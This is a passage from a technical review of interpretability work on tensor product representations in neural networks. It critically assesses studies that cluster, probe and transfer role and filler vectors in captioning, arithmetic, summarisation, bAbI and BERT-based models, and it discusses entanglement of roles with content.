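| 9 | determiners 90%, nouns 10% |
| 0 | prepositions 64%, full stops 16%, verbs 14% |
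| 4 | spatial prepositions 72%, other prepositions 19% |
| 6 | prepositions 59%, full stops 14% |
| 8 | verbs 37%, prepositions 36%, full stops 20% |

Two of the ten clusters mark a position in the caption and are unrelated to grammar. Of the other eight, only clusters 4, 7 and 9 consist almost entirely of one part of speech. None is a verb cluster, and the one with the largest share of verbs has almost as many prepositions. These figures are less reliable than those for *k* = 2 because they come from inspecting the first 100 captions by hand.

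The vectors alone don't determine whether TPGN has two roles, ten or seventeen. Researchers who look for parts of speech without labelled examples face the same problem and have conventions for handling it. For example, *Unsupervised Learning of Syntactic Structure with Invertible Neural Projections* (2018) uses 45 clusters because the standard corpus of newspaper text has 45 tags, and it compares its results with several other systems on the same two scores. One score assigns each cluster its most common tag and counts the words tagged correctly. The other, V-measure, also falls when a single part of speech is spread over several clusters, as prepositions are in TPGN. Computing such scores for both TPGN and the ordinary captioning network it outperformed would show how much of the match with parts of speech comes from unbinding.

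### Tagging sentences

In a follow-up, *Attentive Tensor Product Learning*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2018) tested unbinding vectors by using them as input to a part-of-speech tagger. They first trained a network, without grammatical labels, to read a sentence and reproduce it word by word. Its unbinding vectors are weighted mixtures of fixed, mutually perpendicular vectors. The researchers then trained the tagger on these vectors, using newspaper sentences that people had labelled. It tagged 97.3% and 97.4% of words correctly in two test sets, compared with 97.2% and 97.3% for Stanford's tagger. They concluded that the unbinding vectors capture grammatical information.

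The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the tagger also receives the words. Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a tagger trained on labelled sentences can do well from the words alone. The unbinding vectors might contribute a lot or nothing. To find out, one would have to train the tagger once without the vectors and once without the words. Good results from a tagger trained without the words would still leave some doubt, because the network computes each vector to output a particular word, so the vector may help identify that word.

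The same vectors did less well in a program that works out the full grammatical structure of a sentence. Its F1 scores were 90.0 and 90.8, compared with 92.8 and 92.1 for an earlier system based on ordinary LSTMs. When the researchers supplied the correct division into phrases and the program only had to name them, its scores rose to 96.3 and 96.5. The earlier system had to find the phrases itself, so its results aren't comparable with these higher scores.

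### Word problems and programs

Chen and colleagues' network, TP-N2F, translates a word problem into a short program. Given a problem in which 60% of a number, minus 20, is 88, it outputs three steps: add 20 and 88, divide 60 by 100, and divide the first result by the second. Each step has an operator $r$ and two arguments, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The part of the network that writes the program treats its internal state as if it had the form

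$$H = a_1 \otimes r \otimes p_1 + a_2 \otimes r \otimes p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for "first argument" and "second argument". The role of 60 in the second step is thus "first argument of divide", which is itself a binding of an operator and a position. To get an argument back, the network unbinds the position and then the operator.

Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors that unbind each operator, such as "add" or "divide", into a single point and grouped the points into three to six clusters. With five clusters for the mathematics problems, the four arithmetic operators group together, as do operators for squares and volumes. With four clusters for a second dataset, of Lisp programs, functions that process text form a group. Chen and colleagues plot the clusters but do not score how well they match any independent classification of the operators.

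They point out that nobody told the network what the operations mean, but the training data contain the correct program for each problem, and the network has to predict the operator from this vector at each step. Supervised training therefore explains why "add" and "divide" have different vectors. Only the similarity between some operators was learned without labels, and it need not reflect meaning. Addition and multiplication may also be close because both are common, or because both occur in the same kinds of problem.

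On the input side, TP-N2F has a list of 50 roles and selects among them softly, as TPRN does. Chen and colleagues interpreted these roles by inspecting selected questions. In their reading, role 12 marks what the question asks for, and role 3 marks the information it provides. Both labels are plausible and would be useful for solving problems, but there are no counts for them like those for TPRN's determiner role. In one example, the word "a" occurs twice with different meanings, and the network gives both occurrences the same role but different fillers. Chen and colleagues take the fillers to represent the difference in meaning, which is reasonable if the two occurrences have the same function in the question.

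### Numerators and denominators

The most striking role analysis is of the TP-Transformer, which Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues trained on school and university mathematics in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019). It is a version of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A Transformer keeps a vector $z_t$ for each position $t$ in its input and updates them in a series of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* let each position retrieve information from the others. To retrieve information for position $t$, a head computes a query for $t$, and a key and a value for every position. It gives position $i$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, which is larger when the key at $i$ fits the query at $t$ better, and returns the weighted average of the values.

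The TP-Transformer treats this average as a filler. Each head also computes a role vector from the state of the retrieving position, and multiplies the two entry by entry (written as ⊙):

$$\bar v_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad r_t = W z_t + b, \qquad \text{binding}_t = \bar v_t \odot r_t$$

For example, (1, 2) ⊙ (3, 5) = (3, 10). These products are the diagonal of the outer-product grid, so a head with 64-entry vectors passes on 64 numbers instead of 4,096. The layer then transforms the results from its eight heads and adds them together. The role vector scales each of the 64 entries of the retrieved content separately, and an ordinary attention head is the special case in which every entry of the role vector is 1.

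Schlag and colleagues explain the advantage of role vectors with the expression (a/b)/(c/d). Suppose the position of a retrieves b, the position of c retrieves d, and a position in the next layer retrieves from both a and c. In a simplified Transformer with one head and no other processing, this last position receives a sum of contributions from a, b, c and d. The sum would be the same if a had retrieved d and c had retrieved b, so the network couldn't distinguish (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b). With role vectors, the positions of a and c multiply what they retrieve by different vectors, so the sums for the two expressions differ. The paper acknowledges that real Transformers have other heads and nonlinear steps that can also remove the ambiguity, so the argument shows that roles help but not that they are necessary.

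The TP-Transformer correctly answered 81.9% of new problems of familiar types, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary Transformer. A smaller TP-Transformer, with slightly fewer weights than the ordinary one, reached 80.5%. Such gains don't show what the role vectors represent. *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (Soulos, Rao and colleagues, 2022) states that the role vector "is intended to act as a structural encoding" independent of content, and reports better translations into Turkish and Inuktitut with small training sets. But an extra multiplication could improve translation whether or not the roles encoded structure as intended.

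Schlag and colleagues collected the role vectors that one randomly chosen head in the last encoder layer produced for 128 arithmetic problems, and grouped them into 20 clusters. The network reads problems one character at a time, so each digit has its own role vector. Inspecting the clusters by hand, they found that digits in numerators and digits in denominators fall into separate clusters. Cluster 9, for instance, contains the last digits of numbers in numerators, and cluster 6 contains the last digits of those in denominators.

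When one fraction is divided by another, the clusters in the second fraction are swapped. This is correct because (a/b)/(c/d) equals ad/(bc), so d belongs in the numerator even though it is written below a line. A digit's correct cluster can't be determined from the digit or its position in the string, and a label such as "comes after a slash" would also put d in the wrong cluster. The finding is therefore better evidence of a structural role than anything in the captioning study, where the previous word might explain much of the result.

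The evidence is still only a handful of printed examples, all from problems that the network solved correctly. Schlag and colleagues call the results initial and don't report how many digits in the 128 problems follow the pattern. They analysed only one of the layer's eight heads. They chose it at random, which avoids picking the most impressive one, but it may still be unusual. The choice of *k* = 20 clusters also affects the labels. The numerator "role" combines several clusters, for last digits and other digits, which the analysts grouped because they already had numerators in mind. A fair test would be easy to run because a computer generated the problems. A short program could mark every digit as belonging to the numerator or the denominator, and the researchers could count the matches for every head and for several values of *k*.

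Like the TPRN study, this study does not repeat its analysis on the ordinary network for comparison. The equation for $r_t$ shows that the role vector is a linear function of the position's state, so any distinction between numerators and denominators in the role vectors must already be in the state. An ordinary Transformer that solves the same problems may well contain the same distinction in its states.

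Schlag and colleagues also interpret one head in the last layer as representing the relation "second argument of division". They show which positions it retrieves from in three examples. Digits in a denominator retrieve from the division sign, and in the third example the head skips −297, a number in a numerator that stands between two numbers in denominators. This pattern fits the label, but it is in the attention weights, which every Transformer has and which show where the filler came from. To connect the pattern to the role, they would have to show that the head's role vectors are alike whenever a digit is a second argument and different when it is not.

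### Probing a summariser

Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) returned to using a list of roles in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*. Their version of the TP-Transformer has a dictionary of 50 role vectors in each layer, and every head takes a weighted average of them. They trained it to write summaries, mostly of news articles. It did better than an ordinary Transformer on three of four datasets, while the original TP-Transformer, which has continuous roles, did worst on all four.

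The selection was almost discrete. In more than 90% of cases, a single role had over 98% of the weight, so the problem with soft mixtures in TPRN hardly arises here. But a word's full role vector joins the choices of all eight heads, which allows $50^8$ combinations, or about 39 trillion. An analyst could still list the words that select each entry in one head, as Palangi and colleagues did. Jiang and colleagues used probes instead.

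They tested the part of the network that writes the summary. From its vectors, the probes had to predict four properties of the word or phrase that it was about to produce: part of speech, grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), semantic role (such as who did something and to whom), and type of named entity (such as person or place). The scores for the last layer, on a scale from 0 to 100, are:

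| Property | Roles | Fillers | Bound together | Ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Grammatical relation | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Semantic role | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Type of entity | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the roles encode grammar and the fillers encode meaning. They emphasise that the roles do worse on entity type, which depends on meaning, than on part of speech. But the fillers do better than the roles on all four properties, including the grammatical ones, in all six layers.

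This is partly a consequence of the design. The network computes the weights for the 50 roles from the filler, so the role cannot contain any information that the filler lacks, and a powerful enough probe would always do at least as well on fillers as on roles. Comparing the fillers with the ordinary Transformer's vectors is more revealing. If the roles encoded grammar in place of the fillers, the fillers should predict grammar less well than those vectors do. For part of speech, Jiang and colleagues report that the fillers do one or two points worse in the first three layers but slightly better in the last three. So the fillers still encode grammar, and binding them to their roles adds only 0.6 points for part of speech in the last layer and nothing for grammatical relations.

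Differences this small are hard to interpret. The labels come from automatic taggers, which make mistakes. Each network was also tested on summaries it had written, so the scores in the last column are for different sentences from the others. A network that wrote simpler sentences would be easier to probe.

Scores for different properties are also hard to compare because some properties are easier to guess than others. The roles score 71.8 on semantic role and only 42.2 on entity type, but if one semantic role is very common, a probe could score well by nearly always choosing it. Jiang and colleagues do not give the score for always guessing the most common label. The semantic-role score hardly changes between layers, while the part-of-speech score climbs from 36.1 to 56.0, which would make sense if guessing accounted for much of the semantic-role score.

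A stricter check is a *control task*. The analyst gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "beach" is always in category 7 and "plane" always in category 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe predicts them nearly as well as it predicts parts of speech, it may be recognising individual words and memorising their labels, and its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about grammar. Larger probes are more likely to memorise in this way. The main text of the paper describes a probe with several layers, but the appendix describes a single linear layer, and the paper has no control task to show how much this matters.

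In *Emergent Semantic Proto-role Structure in Tensor Product Representations*, a student project presented as a poster, Singh and Smolensky (2022) looked for semantic roles in a TP-Transformer trained on ordinary text. They described each noun phrase by properties such as whether the thing it refers to acts intentionally or changes state, sorted these descriptions into eight clusters, and tried to predict the cluster from the network's roles. Accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 24.5%, depending on which heads they used. Always guessing the largest cluster would score at least 12.5%, and more if the clusters are unequal, so the lowest of these results may be no better than chance.

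The poster's most definite claim is that role 10 means "agent", because it predicts one cluster strongly and no other. This result comes from the one of several heads that seemed most predictive, and from a large table of statistical tests. Comparing seven clusters with an eighth for each of at least 40 roles takes at least 280 tests, and about 14 in 280 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

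### A probe with the roles supplied

Some recent work avoids the problem of naming roles by fixing them in advance. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies an ordinary Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The model has no binding step, and its training data contain no description of the board. Earlier researchers had still found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors with 192 linear probes, one for each combination of a square and its possible contents.

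Lee and colleagues replaced the separate probes with a single probe in the form of a TPR. The 64 squares are the roles, and the fillers are "mine", "opponent's" and "empty". The probe learns a vector for each square and each filler, and a linear map that turns the network's internal vector into a matrix $B$. Its score for filler $f$ on square $r$ is $r^\top B f$. With 52-dimensional role vectors and two-dimensional filler vectors, it matches the separate probes' accuracy of about 99% with 57.5% as many parameters. The learned square vectors reflect the rows and columns of the board, although the probe received no information about which squares are neighbours.

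Unlike the clustering studies, this study has a correct label for every square, set by the rules of Othello, as well as a baseline from the separate probes and a test by intervention. When the researchers changed the contents of a square in the network's internal vector, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with almost no errors.

The TPR probe provides only limited evidence about roles. If the role vectors have 64 entries, each square can have a vector perpendicular to all the others, so the TPR form places no real restriction on the probe. Lee and colleagues found that this full-size version reproduces the separate linear probes almost exactly. Reducing the vectors to 52 entries restricts the probe only mildly. The intervention shows that the network uses its representation of the board, but the separate linear probes pass the same test. Neither result establishes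 that the network itself represents squares as roles and their contents as fillers.

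## Whether role vectors carry content as well as structure

The Othello probe learns one vector for each square and uses it regardless of what is on the square. McCoy and colleagues make the same assumption when they fit TPRs to ordinary networks, so the vector for "numerator" is the same in 3/7 as in 5/7. A network that computes a new role vector for every word may use one subject vector for "dogs" and another for "cats".

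### What counts as entanglement

Let $W$ be the word that fills a role, $S$ the word's true function in the structure, and $r$ the role vector that the network gives it. The role is entangled to the extent that $r$ reveals the word beyond what the function already reveals:

$$E = I(W; r \mid S)$$

This is measured in bits, like the binding information in the first section. The corresponding quantity for a filler vector $f$, $I(S; f \mid W)$, measures how much structure the filler carries.

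The condition on $S$ is needed because content and structure are correlated in ordinary text. Suppose the subject is "dogs" in 90% of sentences and "cats" in the rest, and the network always uses (1, 0) for subjects. Someone who sees only this vector can guess "dogs" and be right 90% of the time. But they could do equally well knowing only that the word is a subject, so $E$ is zero. A role used only for determiners likewise narrows the word down to a few words, because English has few determiners. If the subject vector is instead (1, 0.1) for "dogs" and (1, −0.1) for "cats", it identifies the word with certainty. $E$ for subjects is then 0.47 bits, the full uncertainty about which word the subject is.

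Entanglement can't be measured when the correlation between word and function is perfect. In stories where dogs always chase and cats always run away, the function determines the word, so $E$ is zero for any role vectors, including those of a network that has only memorised the words. Detecting entanglement requires combinations of word and function that are rare or absent in the training data.

Entanglement is also different from soft selection. A network could give every subject the same mixture of two roles, so that selection is soft but the roles carry no content. It could also give "dogs" exactly role 1 and "cats" exactly role 2 in every sentence, which would make selection discrete and the roles completely entangled with content.

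One weakness of $E$ is that a difference of 0.0001 between two vectors counts as much as a difference of 1. It is therefore also useful to compare how far the role vector moves when only the word changes with how far it moves when only the function changes.

### Why training allows it

Most explicit-binding networks compute roles and fillers from the same source. In the TP-Transformer, roles and values come from the same states, and Jiang and colleagues compute the role weights from the filler. The shared source has to encode the word, so information about the word is available to every role computed from it.

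The training objectives do not remove content from the role vectors. They reward correct answers and, in some networks, near-discrete selection or roles that are perpendicular to one another, but they include no term that constrains how a role relates to its own filler.

Accurate unbinding doesn't require content-free roles either. Suppose the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1) from the first section each had a third entry that is 5 if the word filling the role is "dogs" and −5 if it is "cats". In "dogs chase cats", the subject role would be (1, 0, 5) and the object role (0, 1, −5). The unbinding vector (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it retrieves "dogs" exactly. The same vector retrieves "cats" from "cats chase dogs". A network with these roles would answer every question correctly, even though each role vector also identifies the word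 that fills it.

### Partial results in arithmetic

Some evidence of entanglement in the TP-Transformer comes from *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), in which Russin, Fernandez and colleagues studied whether networks work out an expression part by part. They gave a trained TP-Transformer and a trained standard Transformer about 200 problems for each of six forms, such as $(x_1+x_2)/x_3$, with single digits in place of the variables.

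If the vector at the "+" sign encodes the sum, then the vectors for sums of 5 and 6 should be closer together than those for sums of 5 and 12. To test this, Russin and colleagues took every pair of problems of the same form and calculated the rank correlation between the distance separating the two vectors and the difference between the two results. This correlation is 1 if larger differences always go with larger distances and 0 if there is no relation. As a control, they compared the same distances with differences in another quantity from the same problems.

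| Comparison | TP-Transformer | Standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Digit's vector and its own value | 0.440 | 0.436 |
| Digit's vector and another digit's value | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Operator's vector and its own result | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Operator's vector and another operator's result | 0.122 | 0.167 |

Both networks thus represent partial results to some extent, and the one with explicit roles does not represent them better. Higher correlations don't correspond to higher accuracy either. On problems of the form $x_1+x_2 \times x_3$, the TP-Transformer got 92% right and the standard Transformer 38%, but the correlation for the product was 0.132 in the TP-Transformer and 0.251 in the standard Transformer.

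These figures are for queries. Russin and colleagues report only that other kinds of vector, which for the TP-Transformer include role vectors, gave "qualitatively similar results". The "+" sign has the same function in all 200 problems of a given form, so if its role vector were free from content, it would be identical in every problem. The distances between problems would then all be zero, with no variation to correlate with the sum. Role vectors that vary with the sum therefore carry content.

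How much content the role vectors carry is unknown. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, and results described as "qualitatively similar" could be weaker. Similar sums also tend to come from similar digits, so the vectors may encode the digits instead of the sum. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably encode both. This is a problem for the claim that the network calculates part by part, but digits in a role vector would be content too. A more serious concern is that the role may not carry the same content as the filler. The results suggest that the role carries content from its own position, but the TP-Transformer binds the role vector at "+" to whatever the head retrieves from other positions.

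### One head's copy of the state

Schlag and colleagues measured how much of a state's information a single head retains. Each head in the TP-Transformer reduces a 512-entry state to a 64-entry value vector, from which the network builds fillers. Using 100 samples from the last encoder layer, they fitted a linear map that reconstructs the whole state from one head's value vector. The state's entries have an average square of roughly 1, and the mean squared error of the reconstruction was about 0.017 for the TP-Transformer and 0.009 for the standard Transformer. They conclude that each head captures nearly all the information in the state.

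They do not mention separate data for testing the map. If the 100 samples are 100 vectors, a map with 65 adjustable numbers per entry would reproduce about 65% of the variation even in random noise, so the error on new states is probably larger than the reported error. The average error can also be small even when the map loses a distinction that accounts for little of the state's variation. Still, the map fits these states far better than it would fit random noise.

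The result implies that fillers carry structure, because a value vector that preserves almost everything in a state will usually preserve any distinction in it between numerators and denominators. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that fillers predict grammar better than roles do. The matrix that produces role vectors has the same size and input as the one that produces value vectors, so role vectors could hold as much content, but Schlag and colleagues did not run the test on them.

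### New names in familiar stories

Schlag and Schmidhuber tested whether TPR-RNN, their network for bAbI stories, could use a role with a filler that had never occupied it. The network condenses each sentence into a vector, and five small networks use that vector to compute two entity vectors and three relation vectors. For "Mary went to the kitchen", TPR-RNN retrieves Mary's previous location and subtracts it from memory, then adds the tensor product of a source entity (Mary), a relation (is-at) and a target entity (the kitchen). The source and relation together serve as the target's role.

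Schlag and Schmidhuber grouped the sentences of one task by the similarity of their entity and relation vectors. The vectors for the source entity formed four almost perpendicular clusters, one for each person, regardless of the rest of the sentence. One of the relation vectors formed three less distinct clusters, for moving, picking something up and putting it down. This is good evidence that the network represents the person separately from the action.

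The target entity's vectors separate less cleanly, forming only two clusters, one for the kitchen and the bathroom and the other for the garden and the hallway. Networks trained on this task make fewer than 2% errors on average, so they must be able to distinguish a kitchen from a bathroom. The information may lie in small differences within a cluster. Otherwise it must come from another vector, most likely the relation, in which case "went to" would have a different vector for each destination and the role would be entangled with its filler. Schlag and Schmidhuber note only that such clusters are not "perfectly combinatorial".

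They also added five names to the training stories for eight tasks. Alex appeared in all eight, Glenn in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in one. The network was highly accurate even on combinations of name and task that were absent from training. They attribute this to the separation of entities from relations.

In *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, Park, Choi and Lee (2024) argue that these networks often fail to decompose unfamiliar inputs into good roles and fillers, and that the algebra of binding can't make up for this failure. They swapped names between the bAbI tasks, so that each task's test stories contained names absent from its training stories. TPR-RNN's error rate rose from 0.79% to 8.74%. For Fast Weight Memory (FWM), a related network that reads word by word, it rose from 0.79% to 2.85%.

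Their remedy replaces the part of the network that computes roles and fillers. Each role and filler vector starts as a rough estimate from the whole input, and the vectors then compete for pieces of the input over several rounds. A fixed amount of attention to each piece is divided among the vectors, so the more of a word that goes to the filler, the less goes to the roles. This works against entanglement, although the starting estimates can still put the same content into both roles and fillers.

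Park, Kim and Lee (2024) propose a second remedy in *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*. The network has a separate dictionary of learned vectors for each kind of role and filler, and builds each new vector from the few entries that best fit the input. A role and its unbinding vector share a dictionary where possible. The table gives average error rates over ten training runs.

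| Network | Familiar names | Exchanged names | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR-RNN | 0.79% | 8.74% | 0.14 |
| with competition | 0.69% | 5.61% | 0.32 |
| with dictionaries | 0.65% | 3.50% | 0.17 |
| FWM | 0.79% | 2.85% | 0.73 |
| with competition | 0.45% | 1.21% | 1.23 |
| with dictionaries | 0.75% | 1.96% | 0.75 |

Both remedies reduce the error but don't close the gap. Competition more than doubles the size of TPR-RNN, so the extra parameters may account for some of its gain, but they can't explain much of the gain from dictionaries. The remedies also help a type of Transformer that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Either one raises its accuracy on questions about a single object from 69% to 99%. On questions about three objects, accuracy rises from 56% to only 64% with competition and 69% with the largest dictionaries. The improvement in predicting ordinary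 Wikipedia text is very small.

These results concern performance, and a network can fail on new names for reasons other than entanglement. Park, Choi and Lee tested for entanglement more directly, using a task in which the network memorises pairs of symbols and then has to recall the second when it sees the first. The first symbol should determine the role and the second the filler. The test pairs combine familiar symbols in new ways. They scored how far each vector reflects only one of the two symbols, on a scale where 1 means complete separation. In one setting, FWM scored 0.92 and the version with competition scored 0.97.

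FWM failed the task despite its separation score of 0.92, so good separation is not enough. Its roles for different symbols were far from perpendicular, and its unbinding vectors did not fit the roles they were supposed to unbind. The version with competition did better on both counts but still fell short in the hardest setting, where the version with dictionaries recalled nearly 100% of the symbols.

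Comparing roles with unbinding vectors also gives some indirect evidence about content. The network has access to both symbols when it computes the role, but only to the first when it computes the unbinding vector. If the two vectors are nearly the same, the second symbol can't have changed the role much. Comparing the roles with each other is less useful, because the researchers varied the first symbol and held the second constant. Entanglement would show up if they instead varied the second symbol and held the first constant.

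Discrete-looking dictionaries do not guarantee content-free roles. After combining the chosen entries, the layer adds a second vector computed directly from the input, which can carry anything the dictionary leaves out. Park, Kim and Lee write that the interpretation of such a network is reliable only if its vectors meet the conditions for accurate unbinding. The example with the third entry meets those conditions but is still completely entangled.

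*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) uses unbinding to encourage separation. It trains a network without labels to express each input as a set of bindings, in a compressed form of the tensor product. The network is competitive with other methods on standard measures of separation.

### Moving roles to a new task

Another way to test separation is to move roles to a different task without their fillers. In *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks*, Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues (2019) added a binding layer to BERT, a language model. The layer has 50 fillers and 35 roles, and it uses the same BERT vector to compute a weighted mix of each. A penalty pushes the roles to be perpendicular to one another, though 35 vectors with 32 entries each cannot all be perpendicular.

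The researchers trained the combined network, HUBERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then transferred BERT's parameters, the role vectors, the filler vectors or some combination of these to five other tasks and continued training. They report the best result from the seven possible choices. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| New task | BERT, no transfer | BERT, transfer | HUBERT, no transfer | HUBERT, transfer | Parts moved in HUBERT |
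|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 91.60 | 91.27 | 90.56 | 91.16 | BERT, fillers |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 91.45 | 91.12 | 90.81 | 91.42 | roles |
| Inference (RTE) | 71.12 | 73.65 | 61.73 | 74.01 | BERT, fillers, roles |
| Inference (SNLI) | 90.45 | 90.69 | 90.66 | 91.36 | BERT, roles |
| Sentiment (SST) | 93.23 | 92.78 | 91.28 | 92.43 | BERT, roles |

Transfer improves HUBERT's results on all five tasks but worsens BERT's on three. Moradshahi and colleagues conclude that separating roles from fillers makes knowledge easier to reuse. But HUBERT starts from a lower baseline on four of the tasks, and its largest gain, 12.28 points on RTE, mostly makes up for a baseline more than nine points below BERT's. When each network is judged by its better result, with or without transfer, HUBERT beats BERT on only two of the five tasks. The researchers also tried seven combinations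 for HUBERT and chose the best one using the same data on which they reported its accuracy.

Four of the five best combinations include the roles and only two include the fillers, which fits the idea that structure is more general than content. But when the first task is paraphrase, fillers are about as reusable as roles, since roles help on every new task except RTE and fillers help on every one except SNLI.

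It is also unclear what moving the roles transfers. The paper lists the role vectors among the parts moved to the new network, but not the layer that assigns roles to words. If that layer was not moved, the new network received 35 well-spaced vectors but no rule for assigning them to subjects or objects. The gain of 0.61 points on paraphrase from the roles alone might then come from a good starting arrangement, which would not show whether the roles were free of content.

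A further test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes networks relying on shared words. Such a network would accept that "cats chase dogs" follows from "dogs chase cats". HUBERT at first rejected only 8% of false conclusions of this type, but rejected 70% after additional training on SNLI. BERT's rate rose only from 53% to 55%. HUBERT's larger gain is what one would hope to see from a network that keeps track of roles. However, results on HANS varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers report the best of at least three. On the two other types of false conclusion, HUBERT still rejected only 4% and 11% after this training.

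### Whether some overlap is correct

Language does not divide neatly into structure and content, so a network that separated them completely might represent it badly. Russin and colleagues point out that strict composition from parts may be undesirable for idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their words and grammar. Many useful roles also include content. In Chen and colleagues' program-writing network, the role "first argument of divide" includes the content of the operation but not that of the number that fills the role, so it is not entangled in the sense defined above.

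Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, tried to enforce a separation between position and meaning. Their Transformer keeps two vectors for each word, one with 48 entries for position and one with 720 for meaning, and predicts missing words from the meaning vector alone. The two vectors interact when the network computes attention and in one shared layer afterwards. The model does not use binding, but it raises the same question of whether its position vectors also carry meaning.

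Linear probes predicted a word's position in the document almost perfectly from the position vector but only poorly from the meaning vector. For the word's position within its sentence, the meaning vector explained up to 76% of the variation and the position vector no more than 6%. Some structural information therefore ended up in the meaning vector, even though the model had a separate vector for position.

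When Lequeu and colleagues split the shared layer in two so that position and meaning no longer mixed there, the position vector no longer encoded sentence boundaries. This makes sense, since punctuation and line breaks mark these boundaries, which can't be identified without the text. Grammatical roles also depend on the text. In "the cats that the dogs chase", a reader has to use the words to work out who is chasing.

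But a network can use a word to work out a role without keeping the word in the role vector. The need for mixing explains why roles and fillers come from the same state and may justify structure in the fillers, but it doesn't justify a subject vector that differs between "dogs" and "cats". Even with separation, Lequeu and colleagues' network performed about as well as ordinary versions on standard tasks, and its vectors gave the best or tied for best results on 42 of 65 linguistic properties.

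How much entanglement matters depends on what someone wants to read from the role. The roles with the third entry still show correctly which word is the subject, but someone who assumed that they contained only "subject" would be wrong. Researchers call this problem *leakage* when it occurs in networks that make predictions from human-named concepts.

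## Grammatical role, word class or position in the sentence

An analyst can mislabel a role vector even if it carries no information about the word that fills the role. Suppose a network gives one role to "spy" in "The spy helped the poet" and another to "poet", and does the same for any nouns that replace them. The analyst might call the first role "subject", but it could instead mark the second word, the first noun, the word before the verb or the person who did the helping. If the analyst had only compared "spy" with "helped", the role might just mean "noun", and if the subject were always "spy", it might mark that word.

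### What a fixed template hides

More sentences of the form "The … helped the …" would not distinguish between these readings. The subject is always the second word, so labelling by grammar and labelling by position group the same words under different names, and a TPR fitted with either labelling has the same error. McCoy and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left positional roles out of one experiment for this reason. Positional roles would also cover the two occurrences of "the", but these are the same in every sentence, so their bindings only add a constant to the sum, and the fitted model already has a constant term.

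In the notation used for entanglement, let $G$ be a word's grammatical function, $P$ its position and $W$ the word itself. A role $r$ carries grammatical information beyond the word and its position to the extent of

$$I(r; G \mid W, P)$$

In a fixed template, $P$ determines $G$, so this quantity is zero for every network, including one that tracks grammar perfectly. Separating the readings takes sentences in which they point to different words:

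| Sentence | Subject of "helped" | Helper | First noun | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spy helped the poet | spy | spy | spy | spy |
| The clever spy helped the poet | spy | spy | spy | clever |
| The poet was helped by the spy | poet | spy | poet | poet |
| The poet who the spy helped smiled | spy | spy | poet | poet |
| After the baker left, the spy helped the poet | spy | spy | baker | the |

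In the passive sentence, the subject is not the helper, but it is still the first noun and the second word. A researcher who tested only active and passive sentences could therefore mistake position for grammatical role. In the sentences with the relative clause and the clause moved to the front, the subject is not the first noun. Each noun also has to appear in both functions to rule out an effect of particular words. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) applies this principle to BERT by varying the verb's arguments, the sentence structure and the words.

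### Comparing role schemes

One can also compare rival interpretations. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) did this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* for networks with no built-in roles. They trained small networks to encode a sequence of up to six digits as one vector and then produce an output from that vector. For each of six role schemes, they fitted a TPR to the vectors and passed the approximations to the part of the network that produces the output, without further training. The *substitution accuracy* is how often the output is still correct.

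The table gives results for networks that read and write in one direction, averaged over five training runs. "Neighbours" means the digits on either side, "tree" means the position in a tree that groups digits by value, and "none" gives every digit the same role, so the order of the digits is lost.

| Task | Both ends | From left | From right | Neighbours | Tree | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
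| Copy | 99% | 87% | 11% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse | 100% | 6% | 99% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Alternate between the two ends | 99% | 27% | 18% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort | 92% | 90% | 90% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The inputs and the network design are the same in all four rows, so the differences come from the task. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and for that task a representation without order works almost as well as any other. When the researchers changed the design, the part that writes the output had more influence on the roles than the part that reads the input. Only tree positions fitted the networks that both read and wrote along a tree. A network is therefore likely to learn grammatical roles only if they help with its task.

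A good fit is limited evidence about what a role means, because a richer scheme can imitate a poorer one. "Both ends" can reproduce "from left" by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-hand position, so its score of 100% for reversal does not show that the network keeps track of the left end. Having more roles does not guarantee a better fit, however. In McCoy and colleagues' 2026 experiments on letter sequences, the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and "both ends" had 21, yet "both ends" fitted better for every network and every order-dependent task.

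The other limit is that the list may not include the right scheme. No scheme fitted the networks that read and wrote in both directions at once. Soulos and colleagues found something similar in a network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The learned roles gave 94.83% correct outputs, while the best hand-made scheme, neighbours, gave 44% and position from the left gave under 7%. If the researchers had compared only the hand-made schemes, they would have picked neighbours, even though it gave wrong outputs more than half the time.

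### Sentence encoders that nearly ignore structure

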